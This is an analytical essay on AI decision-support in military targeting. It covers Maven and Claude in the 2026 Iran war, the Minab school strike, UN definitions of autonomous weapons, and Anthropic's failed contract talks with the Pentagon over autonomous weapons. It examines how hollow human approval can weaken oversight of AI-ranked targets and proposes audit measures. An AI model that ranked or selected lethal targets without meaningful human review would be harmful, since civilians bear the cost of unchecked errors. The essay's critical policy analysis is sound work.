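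Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven combined radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggested weapons and a direction of attack. A commander could then choose by clicking on the screen. In late 2024, Maven gained Anthropic's language model Claude, and users could ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, ranked by importance.

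Sources disagree about Claude's role in the war. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the AI systems involved, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes. An amendment proposed by Ansari (2026) would require the Pentagon to report whether any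 AI had selected targets or authorised attacks without a service member's real-time involvement.

The published figures aren't enough to answer that question either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many officers can work at once, and planners may have examined some of the sites months earlier. Stanley's "seconds" may also refer to the software's speed rather than the time a person spends looking. In the same statement, he says synchronising targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. Judging the human role would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

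### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put it above 170. According to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon's inquiry reached a preliminary conclusion in March, but by 26 November the department still had not published the findings Cooper had promised to release.

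Most of the evidence so far points to a human mistake with old data. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the coordinates while planning strikes on a naval base that had once included the school building. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that such a base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not communicate with one another.

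Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Klare. But O'Connor cites media reports that also blame over-reliance on AI. In May, Cooper testified that the school stood on an "active IRGC [Iran's Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026).

Minab is therefore better evidence about human approval than about AI. The United States chose when the war would start, so nobody had to decide about a fixed site in 25 seconds. The officer who approved the target would probably have made the same decision after studying the same outdated file for an hour. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up this type of error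 if it simply copies current tasks. Requiring someone to look at a recent image of the site before the strike would have addressed the mistake more directly than requiring someone to approve the strike.

Accuracy in recognising objects is a separate problem. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe the software US forces used in 2026, and better recognition would not have updated the file on Minab.

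### Which of these is an autonomous weapon?

The UN characterisation excludes weapons that need an operator's consent to engage, and attacks on a specific target that people have chosen. Applying it to these cases and two earlier ones gives the following results.

| Case | What the software does | What the person does | Autonomous weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot in 2003 | Classifies an aircraft as a missile | Decides to fire, within a minute at most | No |
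| Lavender in Gaza | Rates people as suspected fighters | Approves the target, in 20 seconds by one account | No |
| Maven in Iran | Ranks targets and suggests weapons | Makes the final decision, according to Cooper | No |
| Ukrainian drone, target marked | Steers to the target if the link fails | Chooses the vehicle | Probably not |
| Ship's gun on automatic | Selects missiles and fires at them | Sets the limits and may have time to veto | Yes |
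| Harpy searching a province | Finds a radar and attacks it | Sets the area and the time | Yes |

Rules on autonomous weapons would cover a ship's gun that engages targets on its own but not the human approvals in Gaza, even if the gun's operator had spent longer on each engagement. Suppose an officer spends 30 minutes checking which aircraft are due near the ship, excludes slow objects from the gun's target profile and switches the gun on for a ten-minute raid, during which it fires at five missiles. The officer has spent an average of six minutes per engagement, 18 times as long as the reported review in Gaza, and has checked for the most serious mistake, which is shooting at a friendly or civilian aircraft.

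There is still good reason to treat the two arrangements differently, because an overwhelmed or doubtful analyst can prevent an attack by doing nothing, and the gun's operator can't. A force can also improve its reviews quickly, by adding analysts or requiring a second source. But a commander can weaken them just as quickly, by cutting the time for each target from ten minutes to 20 seconds, without changing the weapon, the software or the legal category.

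One way to close this gap would be to count an approval as human intervention only if the person has evidence besides the machine's recommendation, time to examine it and real freedom to refuse. Without these conditions, the whole system, from the target database to the bomb, would count as an autonomous weapon. But that classification would depend on records that the attacking state keeps to itself, and it could change from one shift to the next. A simpler option would be to leave the definition alone and write separate rules for decision-support systems, including how reviewers must verify a target and what records they must keep. The main drawback is political, because states took years to agree on a text about autonomous weapons alone.

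### A responsible person still decides

Armed forces can reply that the category hardly matters, because a person bound by the law still makes the decision. An officer must verify a target whether the suggestion came from a scout, a spreadsheet or a language model, and remains responsible for approving a name even if the approval took only 20 seconds.

The UN's response to Minab supports this argument. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. That obligation applies whether people or software put the school on the target list.

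But the mission published this in September, almost seven months after the strike, and American officials did not reply to its request for information. Legal responsibility determines who should answer for an attack, but it doesn't ensure that anyone had the means to judge the attack beforehand. It may also fall on the wrong person. Commanders who demand hundreds of approvals a day limit how carefully an analyst can check each one, and they should answer for that even if the analyst signed the approval. The reply is persuasive only if investigators can see who set the pace of approvals, what the analyst saw and how often analysts refused.

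### An attempt to set the human role by contract

While diplomats argued over a common text, Anthropic tried to write part of the human role into its agreement with the Pentagon. It wanted the permitted uses of Claude to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely. Anthropic argued in a public statement that current models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability.

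Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use in all legal scenarios, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the department's new contract language made "virtually no progress" on either exception. The talks failed at the end of February. President Trump ordered the government to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

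A federal appeals court upheld that designation in a split decision on 25 September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

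The exception on weapons would have made less difference in Iran than one might expect from the dispute. If officers approved every strike, as Cooper says, a commander could have used Claude to rank a thousand targets without breaching the exception. It would have mattered more for future weapons. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons after senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive at any time, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

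The Pentagon's best argument is that a government answers to voters and courts for the weapons it uses, so it has reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful ones it may have. Anthropic could reply that any manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that Anthropic knows its model's faults better than the buyer does.

Unlike a treaty, a contract lets two parties agree on exact terms without waiting for 128 states, but it binds only those two parties. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role, so one supplier's refusal did not keep language models out of targeting. A supplier can't tell whether a military customer is keeping its promise unless the contract gives someone access to the records.

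A contract that addressed the problems in Gaza and Minab would have to regulate human approval as well as full autonomy. It could require the software to show the age of each piece of information, hide its ranking until an analyst has judged the target, and log how long the analyst spent looking at it. Engineers could build all three, and an auditor could check them without deciding what "meaningful" human control is.
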